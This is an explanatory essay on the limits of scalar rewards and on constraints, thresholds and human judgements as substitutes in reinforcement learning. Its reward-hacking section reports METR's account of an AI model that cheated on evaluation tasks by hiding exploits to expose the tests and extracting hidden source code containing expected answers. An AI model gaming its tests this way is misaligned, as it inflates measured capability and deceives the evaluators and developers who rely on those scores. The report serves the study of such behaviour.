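# Human feedback and constraints as substitutes for a scalar reward

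## When a numeric objective cannot be used

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system receives a numeric score for each action and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score over time. This works only if somebody can supply the score. The rules of a board game define one, but there is no ready-made score for a robot cleaning a kitchen to its owner's liking, so the people in charge have to invent one or find a way to do without.

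The kitchen robot is a useful example to keep in hand. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, use one whose goal is cleanliness. At each moment the kitchen is in some state (a pan on the stove, two plates in the sink) and the robot takes an action. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. A trajectory is the record of one evening, as a sequence of states and actions. A scalar reward is a single number for each step, say 1 for every clean item that the robot puts away, and the return is the total over the trajectory. Most work discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

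G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

At γ = 0.9, a point earned ten steps from now counts for about a third of a point earned now. The value of a policy is its average return, and training searches for a policy with high value. The designer is the person who sets the reward.

In the standard form, the reward for a step depends only on the current state and action (and sometimes the next state), not on what happened earlier. Researchers call such a reward Markov. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) points out that this restriction is practical, because Markov rewards suit dynamic programming, a family of algorithms that break a long decision problem into single steps, and therefore fit most existing planning and learning methods. In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, made a much stronger claim, which he named the reward hypothesis, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes"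 amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal.

A designer who follows Sutton in expressing a goal as a scalar reward can fail in three ways. First, there may be no reward function of the permitted form that ranks behaviours as the designer does. Second, a suitable function may exist, but nobody is able to write it down. Third, the system may increase the reward it is given in a way nobody wanted. These failures call for different remedies, though people often group them together as "bad rewards".

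### A goal that no reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three things a designer might mean by a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of trajectories. For each, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward function can express. Their most instructive example has two states and two actions and is small enough to check by hand.

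Suppose the robot moves back and forth between the kitchen counter and the sink. At each station it wipes with either a blue cloth or a green one, and its choice does not affect where it goes next. The owner does not mind which cloth it uses where, as long as it never uses the same cloth at both stations. Of the four possible policies, written with the counter first, BG and GB are acceptable, while BB and GG are not.

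Since the cloth does not affect the robot's movements, all four policies visit the counter equally often and the sink equally often. Let c and s be the discounted numbers of visits. Then:

V(BG) = c·R(counter, blue) + s·R(sink, green)

V(GB) = c·R(counter, green) + s·R(sink, blue)

V(BB) = c·R(counter, blue) + s·R(sink, blue)

V(GG) = c·R(counter, green) + s·R(sink, green)

The first two lines together contain each of the four possible terms exactly once, and so do the last two. Therefore V(BG) + V(GB) = V(BB) + V(GG), whatever numbers the designer picks. Both acceptable policies can't be worth more than both unacceptable ones, because the left side would then be larger. A higher reward for blue at the counter raises V(BG), but it raises V(BB) by the same amount.

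Abel and colleagues put the point slightly differently. Any reward that makes the acceptable pair optimal also makes the other pair optimal, and they add that no change to the discount factor or to the movement between states avoids this. They also drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and checked whether any reward could express each set. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward, and the share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies grew less alike. They warn that these trends may not carry over to other environments.

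If the state includes which cloth the robot used last, a reward of 1 for each change of cloth solves the cloth problem. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that a follow-up by Abel's group repairs the two-state example by rebuilding the state in the same way. So whether a reward can express a task depends on how the state describes the world, and a richer description can make an impossible case possible. But the designer then has to know in advance what the state should record, and each addition multiplies the number of states.

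### Limits, risk and keeping options open

The cloth rule is a contrived goal, but *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines three classes of goals that people actually have.

Under Skalse and Abate's strict test, a reward expresses a task only if it puts all policies in the same order as the task does. A weaker test requires only that the desired policy come out best. A Markov reward can meet that requirement for any fixed, deterministic policy, so the question becomes trivial. Skalse and Abate prefer the strict test because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the policy the designer gets depends on how the reward ranks the imperfect ones. That is a fair reason, though the strict test also makes impossibility easier to prove.

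Suppose a designer has several objectives, each with its own reward. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can reproduce the designer's ranking of policies only if that ranking corresponds to a fixed weighted sum of the separate rewards. Outside degenerate cases, this excludes strict priorities (safety first, speed only as a tie-breaker), judging a policy by its worst score, counting how many thresholds it meets, and maximising one quantity on condition that another reaches a threshold. An ordinary instruction such as "Clean as much as possible, but break no more than one item a night on average" has this last form. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) has since developed an axiomatic framework for strict priorities.

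Markov rewards also generally cannot express caution about risk. A person may prefer a sure 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this by applying a concave function to the total, so that each further point adds less. Skalse and Abate show that no Markov reward can imitate such a function when γ is at least 0.5, as it nearly always is in practice, because two rewards that rank all conceivable trajectories alike have returns that differ only in scale and by a constant. Exceptions exist in particular environments where few trajectories can occur.

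The remaining class of tasks concerns what the system could do, as opposed to what it does. For example, a robot might be required to always be able to get back to its charging station, whether or not it goes back. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal. For any single known environment, someone can write a reward that matches the task by listing the states from which the robot cannot return and penalizing each one. No single reward matches the task in every environment, unless the task does not depend on the environment. They count this as a failure in practice, because listing those states requires knowledge that the robot was supposed to gain by learning.

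### When a reward does suffice

Bowling and colleagues asked the reverse question. What must a goal be like for a Markov reward to capture it? They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a finite record of observations and actions, and they prove that a reward exists exactly when the preference meets five conditions. Four of these are the classical axioms of rational choice from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

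- Completeness: the person can compare any two prospects, if only to be indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: the preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: a preference for A over B survives when one mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third prospect.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth is new, and they call it temporal γ-indifference. Put the same event in front of two histories, and the gap in desirability between them must change by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that event. (The discount factor in this theorem may vary from event to event, which makes it more general than the fixed γ above.)

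These conditions help to sort the failures by how fundamental they are. The cloth rule violates only the fifth condition. If the blue cloth was used at the counter, the owner prefers the green one at the sink, and vice versa. The earlier event reverses the preference, which no factor between 0 and 1 can do. Adding memory to the state fixes this, and Bowling and colleagues treat one risk-sensitive example in the same way.

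Limits on averages are harder to repair. An owner might allow at most one expected breakage a night. A careful plan cleans 10 items and breaks none, while a hasty plan cleans 20 and breaks 2. The hasty plan exceeds the limit, so the careful plan wins. If the robot instead tosses a coin each evening and stays idle on tails, the careful plan averages 5 items and no breakages, and the hasty plan averages 10 items and one breakage. The hasty plan is now within the limit and wins. Mixing both plans with the same third option reverses the preference, which violates the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues construct a case of this kind, and a second in which a limit violates the continuity axiom. If either axiom fails, then by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem no utility function has an average that matches the preference, even one that depends on the whole history. The owner still has this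 goal, even if a decision theorist concludes that it is defective.

A set of limits can sometimes express a task that a single reward cannot. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) returns to the two-state example with two rewards instead of one, and requires only that the return on each stay above a lower bound, without maximising either. The first reward is 1 for each use of the green cloth, the second is −1, and both are 0 for blue. With γ = 0.9 and bounds of 2 and −8, the discounted number of uses of green must lie between 2 and 8. Using green at both stations scores 10 and using blue at both scores 0, so both policies fail. If the robot strictly alternates between the stations, the two acceptable policies score about 5.3 and 4.7, and both pass.

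Miura's general result covers any finite list of deterministic policies sorted into good and bad. If no good policy produces exactly the same discounted pattern of states and actions as a bad one, some set of rewards with lower bounds separates the two groups. The theorem shows that such bounds can express distinctions that a single maximised reward cannot, but it does not guarantee that a few bounds will be enough. The number needed never exceeds the number of bad policies, which could itself be large, since a robot with only 20 states and two actions has over a million deterministic policies. Miura also offers no algorithm for finding the bounds.

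### The dispute over whether reward is enough

Silver and colleagues give the best-known defence of scalar reward, but they address a somewhat different question. They hypothesise that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. In a footnote, they distinguish this hypothesis from Sutton's claim that rewards can represent all goals.

Silver and colleagues argue that pursuing a single goal in a rich world can require many abilities. A robot that maximises cleanliness in a real kitchen has to recognise dirty utensils, handle them, remember where they belong, and follow enough conversation to foresee the next mess, so nobody has to write an objective for each ability. As evidence they point to AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of 0 until the last move and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It learned openings, tactics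 and endgames together, whereas earlier researchers had given each its own objective and then struggled to combine them. For goals that are hard to define, Silver and colleagues would let a person provide the reward, through a thumbs-up or a questionnaire.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that a scalar reward may account for some abilities, such as learning and imitation, but they object to limiting the reward to a scalar. Silver and colleagues had said that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted combinations miss solutions that people want. Suppose that one policy scores 10 for cleanliness and 0 for quiet, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. With any weights that add up to 1, one of the extremes scores at least 5 and the compromise scores 4, so no weighting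 selects the compromise. A robot that alternated between the extremes would average 5 on each, but that would not satisfy an owner who wants every evening to be bearable. Vamplew and colleagues also reject the idea that scalar reward is the general case and multiple rewards a special one, because a single reward is just the case in which the number of rewards is one.

Part of their evidence comes from biology, where hunger, thirst and pain matter to an animal in proportions that shift with its condition. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) concedes that a designer can include these shifting weights in the state, so having many drives does not by itself rule out a scalar reward. On that paper's account, the form of a drive does resist scalar reward, because an animal has to keep its body within survivable bounds. The drive is therefore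 a minimum to satisfy, with the same structure as the owner's limit on breakages.

The theorems about Markov rewards do not refute Silver and colleagues' hypothesis, because it lets the reward come from an environment that may depend on the whole history, which allows for the memory that the cloth rule needs. But their own argument limits how useful the hypothesis is to a designer. They suggest that almost any reward would produce sophisticated abilities in a rich enough world, even one point for each round pebble collected, because a system that maximised this reward would have to learn about tides, tools and persuasion. If so, those abilities are no evidence that the system behaves as the designer wants. Vamplew and colleagues have the stronger argument about how to get wanted behaviour. They point out that the pebble collector closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment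 in which a superintelligent machine consumes all available resources to make paperclips.

### A reward that nobody can write

Vamplew and colleagues point out that even if some scalar reward would produce the right behaviour, people may not be able to construct it. For example, describing a squirrel as maximising "survival" does not give an engineer a signal for training an artificial squirrel.

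A reward function needs a value for every event that matters, and those values must be in the right proportion to each other. Abel and colleagues quote an earlier paper by Michael Littman and others on how hard it is to put a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. Most robot owners have never needed to decide how many clean plates make up for one scuff. In practice, designers guess the weights, train the system, look at what it does, then adjust the weights and train it again.

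Abel and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that takes a task, such as a list of the acceptable policies, and a complete model of the environment, and either returns a reward that fits the task or reports that none exists. However, the designer lacks these inputs. Someone who could list every acceptable policy for a robot in a real kitchen would have little need for the robot to learn. The model of the environment must also be correct. Abel and colleagues prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward suits all of them.

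Having a person assign rewards live does not help much. Abel and colleagues cite a finding by James MacGlashan and others that the rewards people give tend to depend on the learner's whole policy, not just the current state. Such rewards carry information, but they are not Markov. For example, an owner may praise a clumsy robot for wiping a counter but give a skilled robot nothing for the same wipe.

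### A reward that the system games

Reward hacking means raising the measured score through behaviour the designers did not want. It can happen when the measure differs from the designers' goal. For example, if an owner scores a robot's cleaning by what is visible on an occasional inspection, the robot can score as well by pushing dirty pans into a cupboard as by washing them.

In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported a current case from its tests of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. On some tasks the model did not solve the problem as set. In one it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests used to score it, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected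 answer. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows, and it detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had run on the same agent setup.

The horizon then depended on what METR did with the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
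| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Every row uses the same model and the same recorded runs, yet the highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest. The estimates differ because each reflects a different human decision about which ways of succeeding are legitimate. METR was scoring a finished model, but if a developer had used the same score as a reward and counted the exploits as successes, training would have reinforced the exploits.

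### What people can supply instead

People who cannot supply a usable number can often supply something else, and each substitute suits some of these failures better than others.

The most direct substitute for a scalar reward is a limit. The owner can say "no more than one breakage a night" without deciding how many clean plates a breakage is worth. Limits can express goals that no scalar reward can, as the results on thresholds show. They are also easier to write, because a threshold can be in units the owner already understands. They help less against gaming, because they block only the loopholes that somebody foresaw, and a system can game a badly measured limit just as it can game a badly measured reward.

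A designer can also restrict the search by giving each adjustable setting, such as arm speed or grip force, a minimum and maximum value. The search never tries values outside these ranges, so it cannot find exploits that depend on them. The ranges don't determine which of the remaining behaviours is best.

When the owner can recognise good results but cannot define a numeric reward for them, the natural choice is to have a person evaluate what the system produces. The evaluator can review a stretch of work and rate it bad, neutral or good, or describe what was wrong with it. Written criteria make these judgements easier to repeat, but a system trained against them can learn to game them, as it can a numeric reward.

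An evaluator can say which of two behaviours is better without using a scale or assigning weights, so comparisons also help when nobody can write the reward. But designers often then fit a reward model, a learned function that predicts the human judgements and supplies a score for training, and this brings back the other problems of a numeric reward. The system can game the score. Skalse and Abate also observe that most reward-learning algorithms fit a scalar Markov function to their data, which is the wrong form for a goal that contains a limit. Stating the limit separately avoids that mismatch and leaves the evaluator fewer behaviours to compare. How many fewer, and whether a person can judge the rest, depends on the task and on how well the designer chose the limits.

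## Limits on behaviour in place of reward weights

An owner who can say "no more than one breakage a night on average" needs a training method that uses this limit directly, without first converting it into a penalty per breakage. Researchers usually write such a problem as a constrained Markov decision process, for which the standard reference is a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. A constrained Markov decision process has the states, actions and reward of ordinary reinforcement learning, plus one or more cost functions, each with its own threshold. In the kitchen, the reward might be 1 for each item cleaned and the cost 1 for each item broken.

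Let J(π) be the average total reward of a policy π, let Jₖ(π) be the average total of cost k, and let dₖ be the threshold for that cost. The task is then:

maximise J(π) subject to Jₖ(π) ≤ dₖ for every k

A policy is feasible if it meets every limit, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest return. A policy that exceeds a limit is worse than any feasible one, however high its return, and staying further below a limit than required does not make a policy better.

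### How a multiplier finds the weight

Most training algorithms can only raise one number, so they need a weight between reward and cost after all. The Lagrangian method makes finding this weight part of the training. It assigns each constraint a multiplier λₖ, which can't be negative, and combines everything into one expression:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ₁(J₁(π) − d₁) − λ₂(J₂(π) − d₂) − …

Training searches for the policy that maximises L and the multipliers that minimise it. If a policy breaks a limit, raising that limit's multiplier lowers L without bound. If a policy meets every limit, L is lowest when the multipliers are zero, which leaves the plain return. So the policy with the highest L under its least favourable multipliers is the one with the highest return among those that meet every limit.

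In practice the algorithm alternates between the two searches:

1. Keep the multipliers fixed and train the policy for a while on the reward R − λ₁C₁ − λ₂C₂ − …, using any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.
2. Run the policy and measure the average of each cost.
3. Replace each λₖ by λₖ + η(Jₖ − dₖ), or by zero if the result is negative. Here η is a small step size.
4. Go back to step 1.

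In the earlier cleaning example, the hasty plan cleans 20 items and breaks 2, the careful plan cleans 10 and breaks none, and the limit is 1 breakage. When the multiplier is 4, the hasty plan scores 20 − 4 × 2 = 12 and the careful plan scores 10, so training favours the hasty plan. That plan exceeds the limit by one breakage, so with η = 0.5 the multiplier rises to 4 + 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 4.5. After two more rounds of the hasty plan, the multiplier is 5.5 and the hasty plan scores only 9. Training then switches to the careful plan, and the multiplier falls. It settles around 5, where the two plans score equally, so the owner doesn't have to guess this value.

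A robot can do better than either plan by tossing a coin each evening to choose between them, which averages 15 items and exactly one breakage.

### Why a fixed weight can't do the same job

A problem with one state and two actions shows why a policy may need to randomise. Action A has reward 1 and cost 1, action B has neither, and the average cost per step must not exceed 0.3. A policy that takes A with probability p has an average reward and an average cost of p, so the best feasible policy takes A with probability 0.3.

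If a fixed penalty weight w replaces the limit, the policy scores p − wp, or p(1 − w). The best choice is always A when w is below 1 and always B when w is above 1. When w is exactly 1, every policy scores zero, so training does not favour 30% over any other frequency. In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy is always among the best. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, note that this does not hold in general under constraints.

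A multiplier does not remove the difficulty entirely. If the algorithm jumped to the best policy in every round, it would switch between always choosing A and always choosing B. With η = 0.1, each round of A would raise the multiplier by 0.07 and each round of B would lower it by 0.03, so A would take up 30% of the rounds. That is the right frequency averaged over training, but the policy in any single round would choose A either always or never.

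Practical algorithms change the policy gradually, and some, including the soft actor-critic algorithm that Roy and colleagues use, also add a small bonus for randomness. Their initial bonus is 0.02 times the entropy of the action choice. With a bonus of that size, a fixed weight can produce the 30% policy in the example, but only if it is close to 1.017. The policy would choose A 92% of the time with a weight of 0.95, and 8% of the time with a weight of 1.05. A designer tuning the weight by hand would have to find that narrow range by trial and error, whereas the multiplier moves towards it because each update responds to the measured frequency.

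### Searching for weights by hand

Roy and colleagues, at the game company Ubisoft's research lab La Forge, aimed their work at computer-controlled characters. In their small test world, the Arena, a character has to reach a green tile. It receives a reward of 1 on arrival and small rewards for getting closer.

The researchers first tried the usual approach, a fixed penalty for each unwanted event. They wanted the character to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time, and have energy left 99% of the time. They tried seven weights for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent for 3 million steps on every combination.

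| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met the requirements and did the task well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marker | 7 | many (all 7 met the requirement) |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

Looking at a marker hardly interferes with walking to a tile, so almost any penalty works. But lava lies in the way, and the character ignores the requirements if the penalties are too low and neglects the task if they are too high. Each new requirement also multiplies the number of penalty combinations by seven, so the same grid for five requirements would take 16,807 runs.

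A finer grid might have found good weights despite the 343 failures, and Roy and colleagues accept that expert knowledge or a better search strategy would reduce some of the work. But failing to meet three simple requirements in 343 training runs is a real problem for a designer.

### Thresholds as frequencies

With a constrained formulation, designers may have to guess thresholds instead of weights. If the cost is an arbitrary quantity, discounted and summed over an episode, few people know whether its limit should be 5 or 50. Roy and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers first had to train without constraints to learn what range of costs to expect.

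Their solution is to use only indicator costs. An indicator cost is 1 on each step where a named event occurs and 0 otherwise, so its average is the share of steps on which the event occurs. The threshold is therefore a frequency between 0 and 1. In the Arena, the algorithm averages over the latest 2,000 steps. If the character stood in lava on 60 of them, the rate is 3%. If the threshold is 1%, the algorithm then raises the multiplier for lava.

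Indicators also let the designer easily require the opposite behaviour by swapping the ones and zeros. Changing a penalty into a bonus is riskier, because a penalty on every step gives the character a reason to end the episode quickly, while a bonus on every step gives it a reason to prolong the episode.

The full Arena task has five limits. The character may look away from the marker on at most 10% of steps and be off the ground on at most 40%. Standing in lava, exceeding the speed limit, and falling below the minimum energy level are each limited to 1% of steps.

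### Why five limits at once stopped the learning

A constraint's multiplier keeps rising as long as the policy violates the constraint, so if the right behaviour takes a long time to discover, the penalty can outweigh everything else. Roy and colleagues tested this by requiring the character never to touch the ground, which is impossible, for 7.5 million steps, and then replacing that requirement with a feasible one for another 2.5 million. With ordinary multipliers, training became unstable and performance collapsed.

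They prevented this by normalising the multipliers so that, together with the weight on the main reward, they add up to 1:

λₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The algorithm now adjusts the underlying parameters z, and the weight on the main reward, λ₀, is 1 minus the sum of the constraint weights. One constraint can still dominate the training, but no weight can exceed 1. Learning stayed stable in the experiment with the impossible requirement.

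With this change, the character could solve the task under any one of the five limits. When all five applied at once, it met them but never learned to reach the tile.

The formula explains part of this. Suppose a₀ is 0 and the parameter of each violated constraint has risen to 3. With one such constraint, the main reward keeps about 4.7% of the total weight. With five it keeps about 1%, so training barely rewards the character for walking to the tile. By the time the character satisfies the limits, it has settled into a trivial behaviour, and most small changes towards the tile break one of the limits. Good feasible policies may exist, but gradual training has to pass through infeasible ones to reach them.

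Roy and colleagues therefore made the task a constraint too. This success constraint requires the character to reach the tile in at least 99% of episodes. Like the multipliers on the limits, its multiplier rises for as long as the constraint is unmet. With this addition, the character learned the task and met all five limits by the end of training.

Success is rare early on, though, so the success constraint gives little guidance at first. The main reward also rewards getting closer to the goal, so the last refinement, the bootstrap constraint, sets the weight on the main reward to the larger of λ₀ and the success multiplier. In the example above, with the success constraint added as a sixth constraint at the same level, that weight rises from 0.8% to 16.5%. The character then learned much faster. These results are averages over five repetitions of 10 million steps each.

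The same method worked in a second world with buildings, tunnels and 50 jump-pads, where the character was trained under four limits and a success threshold of 80%. This took up to 50 million steps.

### How much of the designer's work this replaces

Setting limits appears to take much less training than searching for reward weights. The 343 weight-search runs for three requirements took about 1 billion steps in total, whereas the five repetitions with all five limits took 50 million. The comparison is not quite fair, since each weight-search agent trained for 3 million steps and each constrained agent for 10 million. It also leaves out the preliminary experiments in which the researchers chose settings for their own method, such as how often to update the multipliers. Even so, the difference is twentyfold, and correcting for these factors would probably not eliminate it.

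Roy and colleagues counted training runs but did not study people. No game designer set the thresholds, and no evaluator watched the characters and judged their behaviour. The study shows that the algorithm can meet the frequencies someone has specified. Roy and colleagues did not test whether designers specify the right frequencies or need fewer attempts to get the character they want.

The method also still needs a main reward. The Arena has a convenient one, because arriving at a tile is easy to define and distance to the tile is a natural measure of progress. If a designer has no usable number for the main task, the constraints do not replace it. The success constraint comes closest, but it also requires code that can recognise success.

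Code must also detect every event that the designer wants to limit. In his thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which includes the Arena work, Roy concedes that indicators may not conveniently capture every aspect of behaviour and that training takes longer because the multipliers have to adapt. He argues that the method is still more effective over a whole project because it saves the designer several rounds of redesign, and he recommends constraints as the default approach. His argument is plausible, but it is one practitioner's judgement, and he gives no figures for the designers' time.

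A frequency can also be the wrong thing to limit. If a designer allows a character to spend at most 1% of its steps in lava, the character can avoid lava for 99 episodes and stand in it for the whole of the hundredth, provided the episodes are equally long. The low average would not matter to a player who saw that episode. The designer could add a limit per episode, but only after noticing this gap.

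People can easily recognise some qualities that are hard to detect with code. *Acting with Style* (Aytemiz, Jacob and Devlin, 2021) discusses a racing driver who should look reckless and still finish in time. The usual approach adds a style reward to the task reward, but a designer cannot know what it means for style to count twice as much as speed. The paper proposes that the designer instead set a minimum level of task performance, such as finishing within 30 seconds, while an automatic scheduler pushes the style reward as high as that minimum allows. The style reward comes from the designer's choices between short clips of the character.

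This division of labour seems like the right design to me, because the person judges only what a clock can't measure.

Aytemiz and colleagues tried their ideas on a simplified navigation task. They report no study with designers, so they leave open whether designers would find the threshold easier to work with than the ratio.

### Physical limits for legged robots

Walking robots are a harder test because their designers usually rely on many rewards. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) report that engineers often combine ten or more reward terms to get a natural and safe gait, and that tuning the weights often takes several months. The researchers kept three terms, which reward following the commanded velocity, using little torque and moving smoothly, and replaced the rest with 11 constraints.

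Six of the constraints limit how often something happens, as the indicator costs in the Arena do. They cover joint angles, joint speeds, joint torques, ground contact by anything other than a foot, the height and tilt of the body, and departures from a prescribed gait such as a trot. The other five limit averages: unwanted body motion, foot slip, minimum foot height, maximum foot height, and left-right asymmetry. An engineer who wants the feet to clear 10 centimetres can enter that number directly, and software can read the permitted joint speeds and torques from the robot's description file.

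Kim and colleagues enforce the limits with a logarithmic barrier instead of multipliers. For each constraint they add this term to the objective:

log(dₖ − Jₖ(π)) / t

The logarithm falls steeply as the cost approaches its threshold. The pressure to reduce the cost is 1 / (t × remaining margin). At the paper's setting of t = 100, this pressure is 0.1 when the margin is 0.1 and 1 when the margin is 0.01. A constraint with plenty of margin has almost no effect on training.

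However, the logarithm of a negative number is undefined, and an untrained robot breaks most of its limits. The algorithm therefore starts with a temporary threshold slightly above the current cost. If the limit on body contact is 2.5% of steps and the robot makes contact on 20%, the temporary threshold is 20.05%. This threshold falls with the cost as the robot improves, until it reaches the real one.

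In simulation, the method trained six four-legged robots and the two-legged Atlas, with masses from 11 to 135 kilograms, and all seven met all their limits. The researchers retuned only the torque weight, one of three reward weights, between robots. But they also changed several thresholds to suit the robots' sizes and set the range of Atlas's hip joints by hand after watching videos of it. They then ran two of the four-legged robots on real slopes, stairs and loose planks. In about 25 minutes of outdoor sensor data from one of them, joint angles, speeds and torques fell outside their ranges at rates of 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.2%, below the limit of 2.5%.

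The constraints also transferred better to a different robot. Kim and colleagues tuned the reward weights of a conventional controller with 12 reward terms for one robot, Raibo, then used the same reward weights to train a robot twice as heavy. The heavier robot followed commands poorly and moved its joints far from their normal positions. A heavier robot with different legs produces rewards of different sizes, so the old reward weights no longer balance the terms in the same way. With constraints, the heavier robot followed commands about as well as Raibo.

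They also did a small tuning exercise to illustrate the saving in work. A simulated robot trained with two rewards moved forward, but it bumped its body, slipped and did not trot.

| | Tuning rounds | Velocity reward | Body contact | Foot slip (m/s) | Departure from trot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| Added reward terms | 9 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
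| Added constraints | 3 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.024 |

With rewards, the researchers raised the weight on body contact from 1 to 100 to 10,000 before the contact stopped. They also raised the weight on slipping to 10,000, but this slowed the robot down, so they lowered it to 1,000. With constraints, each problem took one threshold and one round. But the researchers did the tuning for both methods and knew which one they were proposing. The counts of nine and three show how the work differs but are weak evidence of how much time another engineer would save.

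Physical limits cannot always simply be set in advance. Kim and colleagues chose the thresholds for unwanted body motion and foot slip after looking at training logs. They also still had to engineer the remaining rewards, though there were fewer of them. On Raibo, their controller at first followed velocity commands less accurately than the conventional one, with an error of 0.498 against 0.359. They reduced the error to 0.367 by changing the mathematical form of the velocity reward and adjusting its weights.

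### Multipliers for language models

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to large models. It reuses the indicator costs and normalised multipliers from the Arena study, which Girgis also co-authored. The method builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common way to fine-tune language models. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of outputs, subtracts the group's average score from each output's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes outputs with positive results more likely.

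Dividing by the standard deviation causes trouble when there are several signals. Combining the reward and costs using the multipliers and then standardising the total can leave a signal that varies little within the group with little influence, even if its multiplier is large. Suppose one output in a group of 16 breaks a rule, so the cost has a standard deviation of about 0.24. If the main reward has a standard deviation of 1, and the multipliers give the rule a weight of 0.8 and the reward 0.2, their contributions are 0.8 × 0.24 = 0.19 and 0.2 × 1 = 0.20. These are nearly equal, although the rule was meant to count four times as much. Girgis and colleagues instead standardise each signal separately and then apply the multipliers, which preserves the four-to-one ratio.

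They tested both versions on a driving benchmark, with a 3-billion-parameter model that plans a car's path from camera images. The constraints required the car to avoid at-fault collisions, stay in the drivable area, and drive in the correct direction, each in 99% of cases. The main reward covered progress, comfort and similar qualities. The benchmark's overall score runs from 0 to 1 and drops to zero for a scene in which the car commits a serious violation.

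| Training method | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes | In drivable area, real scenes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model, trained on examples | 0.651 | 0.444 | 78.9% |
| GRPO on the overall score | 0.612 | 0.381 | 80.0% |
| GRPO with hand-tuned weights, signals standardised separately | 0.623 | 0.385 | 76.5% |
| Constrained GRPO, signals combined first | 0.743 | 0.436 | 88.7% |
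| Constrained GRPO, signals standardised separately | 0.774 | 0.516 | 92.8% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, an older constrained method | 0.737 | 0.536 | 89.1% |

All three constrained methods beat the hand-tuned weights on both sets of scenes. Training directly on the overall score did worse than no further training, probably because any violation sets the score to zero, so the model gets no credit for partial improvement. PPO-Lagrangian scored higher than the new method on the synthetic scenes, where the car starts from a bad position and has to recover. No method kept the car in the drivable area in as many as 99% of the test scenes.

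In the second test, on school mathematics problems, Girgis and colleagues rewarded short answers and set correctness, correct format and a whole-number result as constraints. The 7-billion-parameter model got 88.7% of the problems right. GDPO, a recent method without such constraints, got 76.8% right with answers half as long. PPO-Lagrangian got 89.1% right with somewhat longer answers. The correctness constraint appears to have stopped the model from shortening its answers so much that it got them wrong.

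The correctness thresholds were 75% for the small model, 90% for the medium and 95% for the large, because a threshold beyond a model's ability would have made the optimisation problem infeasible. The models met these thresholds on the training problems but reached 71.2%, 80.2% and 88.7% on the test problems. A limit that holds in training can therefore fail on new cases, so it needs to be checked on them too.

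Choosing a threshold also requires some idea of what the system can do. Girgis and colleagues say it remains unclear how to choose thresholds that can all be met at once, and that one constraint that cannot be met can stall progress on the others. They suggest starting with loose thresholds and tightening them during training. A designer can set a limit without knowing the right reward weight, but may need several training runs to learn whether any policy can meet it.

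## Parameter ranges and choosing among candidates

Constrained training still needs a main reward. When nobody can write one, an engineer can fix most of the behaviour in advance, leave a few settings open, and have the owner judge the results of different settings.

Suppose the engineer writes a program that makes the kitchen robot wipe a table in straight strokes. The program leaves four parameters open: arm speed, pressure, the overlap between strokes, and the wetness of the cloth. Each has a range, which for speed might be 5 to 50 centimetres per second. A candidate is one choice of value for every parameter, and the search space contains all the candidates. The owner watches the robot wipe with two candidates in turn and says which she prefers. She doesn't have to know what overlap does, and nobody has to choose a numerical penalty for streaks.

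The engineer has already decided much for her, though. If she would prefer circular strokes, no search over these four settings will find them. A range also differs from a constraint such as "one breakage a night" because it restricts the robot's settings, not the results. The engineer can enforce a speed range without running the robot, but the range does not guarantee any particular rate of breakages.

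### How many candidates remain

If each setting can take ten levels, four settings give 10,000 candidates, and each additional setting multiplies that number by ten.

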